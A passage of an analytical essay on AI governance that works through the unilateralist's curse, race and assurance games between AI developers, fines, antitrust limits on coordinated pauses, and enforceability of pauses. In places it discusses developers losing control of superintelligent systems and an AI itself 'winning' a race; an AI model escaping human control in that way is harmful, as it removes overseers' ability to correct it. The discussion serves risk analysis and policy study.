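| C: firms accept large costs for safety unprompted | 0.20 | 33% | 10% |

People who used to believe something like C are probably right to feel that they learned something important from the history of isolation. But it would be a mistake to move all the confidence they lost in C to A, because nearly half of it should go to B.

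Telling A from B requires an event that is much more likely under one than the other, such as a costly binding rule that stays in force, and that firms obey, for three years. Suppose this has a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.6 under B. Starting from even odds, if it happens, the odds become 6 to 1 for B, a probability of about 86%. If the rule collapses instead, the probabilities are 0.9 under A and 0.4 under B, and the probability of A rises to about 69%. It would take about 33 independent cases like isolation to shift the odds towards A as much as one lasting rule would shift them towards B.

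The result depends on A making a definite prediction. Laws are slow to repeal, so a defender of A might say that a doomed rule could easily last three years, and raise the 0.1 to 0.5. The same three years would then move even odds only to about 55% for B. That defence is legitimate, but if A allows rules to last for years, it gives much less reason to expect any particular rule to fail soon.

Isolation is also only one case, which makes it a poor sample. Counting each developer as a separate case doesn't help much, because their decisions were far from independent. OpenAI, Microsoft and the others watched and competed with one another, and the new Bing ran on OpenAI's model.

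Selection could be a worse problem. Developers might have taken many precautions, and people tend to remember the ones they dropped. Suppose critics look for any dropped precaution among five burdensome ones. If C is true and each has a 0.2 chance of being dropped, the chance that critics find at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. Under A they would almost certainly find one, so the likelihood ratio favoring A over C falls from nearly 5:1 to about 3:2.

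The charge of cherry-picking is fairly weak here, because nobody chose isolation as the example after the outcome was known. People had been arguing about it by name since at least 2002, and some had said in advance that any sensible developer would use it. The stronger objection is that isolation was an extreme case, and a firm could refuse it yet accept a smaller but still large sacrifice. OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example, and it should restore a little of the lost confidence in C.

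## What does the unilateralist's curse explain, and does law remove it?

Companies have a commercial motive to drop precautions, but a precaution can fail even if every developer cares only about the public good. When any one of them can connect a dangerous AI to the world, the most optimistic developer determines the outcome, however cautious the others are. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, somebody takes it more often than they should. The curse matters to AI law because laws change who can make that decision.

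One of their historical examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England for hunting, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. With enough landowners able to release rabbits, one of them was likely to misjudge the risk, so Austin needn't have been unusually reckless.

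### The model

Bostrom and colleagues imagine N actors who are all considering the same project. Its true value to everyone is V, which none of them knows. Each actor's estimate equals V plus a random error. The errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, and the project happens if any one actor goes ahead.

Let p be the probability that a given actor mistakes a harmful project for a good one. All N actors judge it correctly with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

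P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical mistake. An actor then wrongly acts only if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability p of 15.9%. This p is the same for each actor whatever the group's size, but the probability that somebody acts rises from 29.2% with two actors to 49.9% with four (where the paper's curve for this probability passes 50%), 57.8% with five and 96.8% with twenty.

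The result also depends on how bad the project is compared with how hard it is to judge. If V is −2, at least one of five actors goes ahead only 10.9% of the time, because someone would have to make a much bigger mistake. If V is −0.5, the figure is 84.2%. So the curse is weak for obviously terrible projects and strong for those that informed people disagree about, which include much of AI development.

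### Can careful actors avoid it alone?

The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item and so paid too much. Experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding less than their estimate, and a developer could similarly refuse to act unless its estimate were well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case in which the projects' true values also follow a bell curve centred on zero. It is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, at least one of four actors would go ahead with the harmful project in the earlier example 8.8% of the time, instead of 49.9%. However, the four would miss an equally good project (V = +1) about 6% of the time, while actors who trusted their estimates would almost never miss it.

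*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on LessWrong, takes this reasoning further with an example in which scientists decide separately whether to publish a risky paper. A scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case the others probably think the paper is harmful, so an optimist should distrust her own optimism and stay silent. But the others can reason the same way. If they would all stay silent whatever they thought, their silence is no evidence of harm, and she should go back to trusting her own judgement.

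Scientists can escape this loop by publishing at random, with the right probability. In the essay's example, 15 scientists each judge correctly 75% of the time, and one who thinks the paper is good should publish it with a probability of about 15%. By the essay's formulas, a harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time, compared with nearly 99% if each scientist follows her own judgement. A majority vote would do much better, getting it wrong less than 2% of the time.

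Real people don't seem to reason this carefully. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, including scenarios for AI researchers and elected policymakers and economic games for members of the public. Participants usually acted alone too often, going ahead when their own information made a step look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them more cautious when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Frontier AI has few developers, so the curse may be weaker there than the model implies, at least for systems their developers consider dangerous.

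### Changing who decides

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good should become less willing to act when any one of them could do so alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. They can share their evidence, adjust their estimates as a careful bidder would in an auction, or keep their opinions about the project and let somebody else decide.

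Even an arbitrary rule for choosing who decides works against the curse. If only the tallest person may act, the group is no more likely to make a mistake than that person. The paper doesn't recommend this rule, since few people would accept it and it offers no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement. But the example shows that much of the benefit comes from having one decision instead of several.

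The table applies different rules to the same kind of judgements, again with independent errors. The harmful project has a value of −1 and the good one +1.

| Who must approve | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project fails to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five actors | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Any two of the five | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| One regulator | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| A majority of the five | 3.1% | 3.1% |
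| Nobody in particular: the five average their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| All five | 0.01% | 57.8% |

The regulator in the table judges projects no better than any of the developers. It makes fewer harmful mistakes because a harmful project now goes ahead only if the regulator misjudges it, whereas before, a mistake by any one of five developers was enough. But it also blocks 15.9% of good projects, which would almost always have gone ahead if any developer could act alone. A majority does better on both counts, but only because it combines five separate judgements. A panel of experts or a legislature might come close to this if its members think independently.

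A licence also permits a project without requiring it, so a harmful project goes ahead only if the regulator wrongly approves it and at least one developer wrongly wants to pursue it. If the regulator's error is independent of the developers', both mistakes happen together only 9.2% of the time. This gives regulators a reason to run their own tests. If they rely on the developers' tests, they are more likely to make a mistake when the developers do, and the figure rises towards 15.9%.

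Bostrom and colleagues note that laws often counter the curse by requiring a democratic decision or giving a particular institution authority over the decision. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), a working version of the same paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas compare their principle with the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of legal authority. Raz held that the normal way to justify authority over a person is to show that she will act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority's directives than by relying on her own judgement. On this view, a developer could think a safety law mistaken in a particular case and still have good reason to obey it.

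The law only works if developers who disagree with it obey it, though. Suppose the regulator correctly forbids the harmful project, and each developer that thinks it worthwhile has a 10% chance of going ahead anyway. With five developers, there is a 7.7% chance that at least one breaks the law. This is far below 57.8%, but the developers most tempted to break the law are also the most mistaken about the harm. For a rule that a single violation can defeat, like Britain's old ban on exporting machinery, even 7.7% may be too high.

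National laws can also recreate the curse among countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that, without relevant international law, the nation with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. If five countries each leave the decision to one regulator, the probability that at least one country allows the harmful project is again 57.8%. If each country instead uses a majority of five independent judges, the probability is 14.6%, nearly as high as for one regulator deciding for the whole world.

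### When one refusal is enough

The last row of the table shows what Bostrom and colleagues treat as the reverse of the curse in the first row. Any one party can spoil a good project, so the outcome depends on the most pessimistic party. In Norse myth, for example, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays dead. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Many vetoes reflect national interests, but some may come from an honest belief that a resolution would do harm.

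A treaty restricting dangerous AI could easily fail in this way. Suppose the treaty has a value of +1 for the world and takes effect only if five governments all ratify it. If each government has a 15.9% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, all five ratify 42.2% of the time and the treaty fails the other 57.8%. Law can remove the curse that makes developers act too often, but a law that needs several governments' approval may not pass, because any one of them can block it by mistake.

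The drafters could let the treaty take effect without all five governments. It would then fail 18.1% of the time if four were enough, and only 3.1% if three were. But a government that stayed out would remain free to do what the treaty forbids, and it may well have stayed out because it thinks the forbidden project is a good idea. This would matter a great deal for a treaty meant to prevent something a single country could do alone, though not much for one whose benefits grow with each new member.

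Veto points inside a country have a similar effect, though they also help laws last. Suppose a bill needs the approval of two legislative chambers and a president, each with an independent 15.9% chance of misjudging it. A good bill then fails 40.4% of the time. Once it is law, however, repealing it requires the same three approvals, and all three mistakenly support repeal only 0.4% of the time. A voluntary precaution, by contrast, holds only while every developer keeps to it.

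The model gives a reason, apart from fines, why a legal restriction might be harder to establish than a voluntary one yet last longer. The 0.4% figure is too low for a real legislature, since politicians belong to parties and hear from the same lobbyists, and a court or an agency may be able to weaken a law without all three approvals. But even after a large correction, three institutions would still be less likely to all abandon a restriction than one company would be to abandon its own.

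### How well does the curse fit isolation?

The unilateralist's curse explains at most part of why voluntary AI isolation failed. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants the common good and that people disagree only about what serves it. OpenAI and Microsoft had products to sell, and a profitable project can appeal to a company that knows it is bad for everyone else. The 2013 working paper by Bostrom and colleagues separates two ways a self-interested actor can go wrong. It may overestimate how much it stands to gain, or it may make no error of judgement but have interests that differ from the common good.

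Adding profit to the example changes which remedies work. Suppose each of the five developers expects a private gain of +1, which offsets the public harm of −1. Each now has a 50% chance of wanting to go ahead, and there is a 96.9% chance that at least one does. A majority vote among the developers no longer helps much, because it approves the harmful project half the time. A regulator with no share in the profits still wrongly approves it only 15.9% of the time. Consulting more developers therefore helps if they merely misjudge the danger, but someone else has to decide when they all profit from the project.

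The history doesn't fit the curse's usual pattern, either. In the paper's examples, most actors hold back and one goes ahead. In one example, twenty countries are able to cool the planet by releasing aerosols, and nineteen decide against it but the twentieth does it anyway. But Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all connected their models to the outside world. If they had voted on it in 2023, the majority would very likely have been in favour. The curse might explain why access came somewhat earlier, since the most optimistic company tends to move first, but not why nearly everybody followed.

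The choice of voters therefore matters a lot. Bostrom and colleagues consider limiting a vote to those capable of carrying out the project, who are easy to identify. They recognize that this could skew the result, because people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to do it. This is a serious problem for AI, since someone who thinks frontier models are too dangerous to build is unlikely to run a company that builds them. Bostrom and colleagues also consider including everyone the project would affect, which is closer to what a legislature does.

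One company's decision also did not connect everyone else's AI, since other developers could still have kept their models offline after Microsoft launched the new Bing. The unilateralist's curse fits better if a single connected system could harm the whole world by itself. Writers on isolation feared such a system, but nobody faced one in 2023. For weaker systems, the first company's decision mattered mainly because it put pressure on competitors.

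Rivalry can produce the same result even when nobody misjudges the danger. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tan (2025) quotes it in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models competitors who recognise a shared catastrophe and race anyway, because each would suffer it even if a rival caused it. Sharing information would remove the curse if the developers were only misjudging the risk, but it wouldn't stop this race.

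### When everybody makes the same mistake

The 57.8% figure also depends on the developers making mistakes independently, which they don't. They read the same research, hire one another's staff and use similar safety tests. Suppose half the variance in each developer's error comes from a source that all five share, such as a test that misses a dangerous ability. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead with the harmful project then falls from 57.8% to about 41%. If their errors were identical, it would be 15.9%, however many developers there were.

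This weakens the curse but also makes voting less useful. With half of the variance shared, a majority of the five approves the harmful project about 11% of the time, up from 3.1%, and if their errors are identical, the majority does no better than one regulator. A commenter on another LessWrong essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru. Anyone who disagrees with the guru seems to be acting unilaterally, but the majority amounts to one person's judgement repeated many times. The commenter recommends thinking independently and acting collectively, so that people don't suppress the disagreements that make a vote informative.

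For the same reason, copying a competitor's policy is weak evidence that the policy is safe. If one company launches a browsing model because another did, the second company adds almost no new judgement about the danger. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for AI welfare, adds that people tend to favour their own ideas. A developer is therefore likely to be too optimistic about its own product, as well as sometimes wrong, and its competitors may share that bias about theirs.

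The essay suggests having outsiders look for flaws in a plan before anyone acts on it. In its example of ten organisations, cutting each one's chance of error from 10% to 3% raises the chance that none of them errs from about 35% to about 74%. A company could seek this review voluntarily and keep its right to decide. There would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one organisation acts wrongly, which is high if the mistake is irreversible.

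### Is acting alone usually a good thing?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the benefits of unilateral action far exceed the costs in most areas. Its heroes include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. People already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to their friends and the threat of prison, and the essay argues that adding a principle of conformity would further hinder progress.

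Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They admit it is "not at all clear" that the world would have been better off if everybody had always followed their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues also write that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church, and they call this implication embarrassing.

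"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers several ways to reconcile its argument with the history of unilateral action. People may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. Humanity may have been lucky, in effect making one long bet on science and innovation that happened to turn out well. Or earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. If the explanation is luck, people should adopt the principle of conformity now. If earlier societies were too deferential and people still are, removing the curse could make things worse.

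Commercial AI doesn't seem to be a field with too much deference. Competition pushes companies towards release, so there is less caution for the curse to correct. The essay also makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where the potential harm is widely understood and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. Advanced AI fits this exception badly, because informed people still disagree about how dangerous it is. But altruists acting alone may well be a minor factor in AI too, since profit is probably the bigger problem.

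A commenter on the essay argued that neither Galileo nor Ellsberg really fits the model, because the people involved didn't share a view of the common good. The Church had different values from Galileo's, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. The cases still show that the wrong group can have authority over a decision. An AI law that gave the largest developers a veto over releases would reduce the number of deciders, but the remaining ones would be companies that profit from the decision.

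Acting alone can also make AI safer. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) call for the United States to pursue both unilateral and cooperative efforts to improve AI safety. One company can add a safeguard or delay a launch without waiting for its competitors. A law meant to counter the curse should restrict risky releases without requiring companies to get permission for every precaution.

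Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions already manage the problem in many areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. He also thinks it very unlikely that a single city would begin a global geoengineering project over the objections of the rest of the world, since countries are used to negotiating such things.

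He thinks the curse is most serious where these protections are missing, which happens with rare but extreme disasters, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies. He names future AI, though not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three. His account suggests that law can do a great deal if it comes in time. He also warns that if a large technology company gave a very popular but harmful product to many people at once, governments would be unlikely to regulate it away afterwards. Smaller companies' products are easier to restrict later, so he thinks large companies have more reason to doubt their first judgement before a launch.

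## How does a binding rule change the choices of competing developers?

Developers may take a step they all know to be harmful if they profit from it, so better judgement isn't enough to stop them. Each might prefer that nobody connects a dangerous system to the internet, but still connect its own because it expects its rivals to do the same. A law can change that choice without changing anybody's mind about the danger, either by making the step less profitable or by assuring each developer that its rivals are holding back too. How well this works depends mostly on how much a developer gains from breaking the law and how likely somebody is to notice.

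### The dilemma and the fine

Two developers each decide whether to release a risky feature or hold it back. If both hold back, each earns 3. If both release, they split the customers, share the cost of the accidents and earn 1 each. If only one releases, it takes most of the customers and earns 4, while its rival earns 0. The table shows one developer's earnings, and its last row covers a law under which violators are caught with probability q and fined F.

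| The developer's choice | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Release, with no law | 4 | 1 |
| Release, with a fine | 4 − qF | 1 − qF |

Without a law, a developer earns 1 more by releasing than by holding back, whatever its rival does, so releasing is what game theorists call a "dominant" choice. Both developers therefore release and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't solve it, because each developer still gains 1 by breaking its promise, whether or not the other keeps its own.

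The fine lowers the expected earnings from releasing by qF in both columns. Once qF is greater than 1, holding back becomes the dominant choice. A regulator that catches half of all breaches needs a fine above 2, and one that catches a fifth needs a fine above 5, which is more than the violator earns in total. If the fine deters both developers, neither pays it and each earns 3 instead of 1. A company could therefore sincerely ask for a law that would fine it for releasing.

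In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield apply this reasoning to AI companies. They ask why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market first, don't all race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make the companies pay for more of the harm that unsafe drugs cause. Drug companies still compete, but they must meet a minimum safety standard.

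Developers also meet more than once, and this gives voluntary restraint a better chance than the table implies. Suppose that a developer that releases today faces a rival that releases in every later round. It earns 4 once and 1 from then on, instead of 3 each time. If δ is the probability that another round follows, holding back pays when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. So two developers who expect to go on competing could keep a restraint alive with no law at all. But the threat works only if each can see what the other is doing, and it is a clumsy one when there are five developers, since retaliating against one violator also hurts the three that behaved. A regulator can fine the violator and leave the restraint in place for everybody else.

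### How much a fine deters

If a law sets the fine at 3% of annual revenue, a company with $50 billion in revenue would owe $1.5 billion for a breach. If the company has a one in five chance of getting caught, its expected fine is $300 million, so the law deters only breaches worth less than that. Launching a major product several months early could easily be worth more.

If the breach is worth $2 billion, better detection alone won't deter it, because the company would come out ahead even if it were certain to pay the $1.5 billion fine. At the original one in five chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion. Regulators can also order a company to withdraw the product, which takes away the gain as well. If q is the chance of detection and F is the fine, a breach worth G then pays only if (1 − q)G is greater than qF. With a one in five chance of detection, withdrawal orders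 raise the largest gain the law can deter from $300 million to just $375 million. With a one in two chance, they raise it from $750 million to $1.5 billion. Withdrawal orders therefore add little deterrence unless inspections make detection likely.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar calculation for India's data protection law. In its example, compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while breaking the law carries a 15% chance of losing 2.5 billion in fines and 1 billion in reputation. The expected loss is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying, and the company would still comply if the probability were only 3%. The paper concludes that the size of the fine doesn't limit compliance, and that companies will break even a well-drafted law if the regulator lacks the resources to detect breaches.

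This is right for the example, where the fine is 25 times the cost of complying. It doesn't hold when a breach is worth more than the fine and the lost reputation combined, because that breach would be profitable even if it were certain to be detected. A duty to publish a safety policy probably resembles the Indian example, because publishing costs little. Breaking a rule that bans a popular product, or delays it for a long time, may be closer to the $2 billion breach.

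### When a law mainly supplies confidence

The dilemma depends on a lone violator earning more than it would if both developers held back. Suppose instead that it earns only 2, perhaps because it alone would bear the blame for an accident. A developer now prefers to hold back if its rival does (3 instead of 2), but to release if its rival releases (1 instead of 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game. It is stable for both to hold back or for both to release, and the developers may both release, the worse outcome, simply because neither trusts the other.

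Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back earns 3p on average and releasing earns 2p + (1 − p), so a developer should hold back if p is greater than 1/2.

Even a fairly weak law can have a large effect in the assurance game. An expected fine of 0.5 doesn't change a developer's choice in the original dilemma, where the payoff from releasing is still 0.5 higher than from holding back. In the assurance game, a developer needs to be 50% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same, and the fine lowers that threshold to 25%. The rival faces the same fine, which makes it more likely to hold back, and the developer knows this. Most of the law's effect then comes from what each developer believes about the others, so inspections that everybody trusts may be more effective than a large fine.

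Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a game of this kind. They think it would risk a great-power war, loss of control over the AI, and an extreme concentration of power in the winning country, so both governments should prefer that neither races. In their illustration, each government gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, one government gets 2 and the other 0. Their table gives the 2 to the government that refrains, but that would make refraining the better choice in every case, so they presumably swapped the two numbers. If the 2 goes to the racer instead, a government should refrain if it thinks the chance that the other will refrain is more than one in nine. This is why they say that even verification that is far from perfect could be enough.

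Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends partly on what the competitors believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing, and varies how bad each thinks a loss of control would be compared with the benefit of winning. If the states are evenly matched and neither fears losing control very much, racing is the only stable outcome. If they fear it more, mutual trust can sustain a pause, and if they fear it enough, each would pause whatever the other did. When one state is ahead, it may prefer to pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake it. If the same is true of companies, fines set as a share of revenue may not deter the laggard, the company the law most needs to deter, because it may have little revenue to lose.

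Anthropic said in 2026 that it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This statement alone doesn't show whether Anthropic thinks it is in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. A company in an assurance game would mean it, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same thing because it would also like its rivals to stop.

An experiment gives some evidence that rivals' conduct matters more than the size of a penalty. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. Each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also paid more, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players facing the 90%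 maximum chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%. Players were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 80% higher in the fullest statistical model. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test the effect of the penalty and looked at the opponents' choices only after finding no such effect, so their result about opponents' choices needs to be replicated. The players also weren't companies with legal advice. If the result does carry over to AI developers, a legislature could gain more by showing each developer that its rivals comply than by raising a fine that is already large.

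### More teams and more information

Real developers choose how careful to be, not only whether to hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of this choice, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

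A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, a reckless team can rarely overtake a more capable one.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε in those cases where it would have won anyway, which is 1/n of the time. The gain and the cost balance when

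s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The formula shows why extra teams are dangerous. One of two teams would have won half the time without taking more risk, so it has a lot to lose from a disaster of its own making. One of five would have won only a fifth of the time, and has less reason to be careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the probability of a disaster is as follows.

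| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in this model, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns it is weak knows that it can win only by taking risks. When everybody's capability is public, the leader has to consider whether the runner-up will cut safety to overtake it. If the leader is ahead by Δ and works at safety s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so it stops trying only when s is no higher than Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

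Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. When enmity and µ are both low, public information can be safer than private information.

The model contains no law, but one is easy to add. When five teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', each works at a safety level of 0.4 and wins a fifth of the time. A law that forced all of them up to full safety would leave those odds unchanged, cut the risk of disaster from 60% to zero, and raise each team's expected payoff from 0.08 to 0.20. A team that went to full safety alone would usually lose the race. So all five could want the law even though none would adopt full safety without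 it.

The results on information are a reason to be somewhat careful with disclosure laws. Forcing developers to reveal how capable their unreleased models are could intensify a close race, whereas making them reveal their precautions could encourage restraint in an assurance game, because each learns that the others are holding back. California's SB 53 mostly covers precautions and incidents, which seems the better choice on this reasoning, though rivals may also learn something about what a model can do from a serious incident.

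### Why developers can't simply agree to stop

If developers would all gain by holding back, they might sign a contract to do so, but in the United States this could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust statute, forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification, and an agreement between competitors to limit output is a classic example. As Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, a joint pause has the same form, since competitors would agree not to develop or release products.

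Safety might not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. A company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who needn't follow a lenient federal policy.

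The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until the problem is fixed. According to Felstead, the antitrust risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, high if they commit to pausing in a formal agreement, and in between if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor. The commitments, notifications and penalties that would make a pause credible would also be evidence of an agreement.

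In the assurance game above, antitrust law reduces each developer's payoff of 3 from joint restraint. If the expected cost of litigation exceeds 1, an agreed pause is worth less than the 2 that a lone violator earns, and the developers again face a prisoner's dilemma.

This risk became more concrete in September 2026, when an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development and so potentially harming their paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes one attempt to provide it.

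According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", meaning that they wanted protection from competitors. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes another structure for safety talks.

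Asking for both is consistent with a real dilemma, because a developer in one benefits from anything that binds its rivals as well as itself. But members of a cartel also want to limit their collective output. The 3s in the payoff table could come from fewer accidents or from higher prices, and the game is the same either way. Askell and colleagues similarly note that price wars are collective action problems for companies but mostly good for customers. An outsider has to find out where the extra earnings come from before deciding whether to help companies cooperate.

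Lawyers disagree about how much joint safety work current antitrust law prevents. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal avenues leave more room for such work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that a new bill would help because uncertainty can deter legitimate collaboration. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into new guidance on agreements between competitors, which would build on guidelines from 2000. Clearer guidance would probably do more for companies that want to share test results than for those that want to stop releasing models.

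A statute requiring developers to stop at defined levels of capability would remove most of the problem, Felstead argues, because developers would be obeying Congress rather than conspiring. He considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. An exemption is weaker because it allows developers to make an agreement without binding those that refuse to sign. That might be enough in an assurance game among a few companies, but in a prisoner's dilemma a company does best by staying out while the others sign.

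### What if the race has one winner?

Fines and retaliation both assume that a violator can still be punished after the breach. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an online essay, argues that this would not be true of superintelligence. Its main example is a pact between governments, but the argument applies equally to companies under a law. In the repeated game, restraint survived because the violator had to keep competing with rivals that no longer trusted it. If one developer gets so far ahead that the others can never catch up, there is no further round and nobody can punish it.

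The essayist adds that the breach could go undetected. Everyone would know within minutes if a country used a nuclear weapon, but a secret project to build superintelligence might look like ordinary AI development, or even safety research, until it succeeded. The essayist also assumes that the prize, though finite, outweighs the penalty for getting caught.

Suppose a secret project has a 2% chance of winning something worth $10 trillion to the company, and otherwise ends in a fine. The fine would have to be more than $204 billion to deter the project. That is four times the annual revenue of the company in the earlier example, which would go bankrupt long before paying it, so raising the maximum fine beyond what the company could pay would not add any deterrence.

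A regulator that can stop a project early can also deter it by lowering its chance of success. If inspections cut that chance from 2% to 0.01%, the project's expected prize falls to $1 billion, and the original $1.5 billion fine is enough to deter it. So the objection is strong against a law that only punishes companies afterwards, but weaker against one that lets inspectors find and close a project before it is finished.

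One reader commented that the essay leaves out a possible winner, the AI itself. A developer that breaks the rules and then loses control of its system loses like everyone else. If a pause gives people time to learn how to build such systems safely, cheating early would give up better odds later. The reader also suggested a simple but painful way to check compliance, which is for nobody to build very advanced chip factories or giant data centres.

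The essayist accepted that factories and data centres are much easier to check than software. But the dangerous threshold is a level of capability, and a better algorithm might reach it with less computing power than inspectors are looking for. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether a permitted data centre was being used for safety research or for something forbidden. And the most reckless developers would be the most tempted to break a pause, since they worry least about losing control.

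This last point weakens the reader's reply. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. A developer that was certain to win and expected nothing from pausing would race at that risk unless it thought a catastrophe was at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. If it put the risk at 50%, the catastrophe would only have to be as bad as winning is good, and at 1% it would have to be 99 times as bad. The danger of losing control therefore deters developers that believe in it, but a law is still needed to restrain the others.

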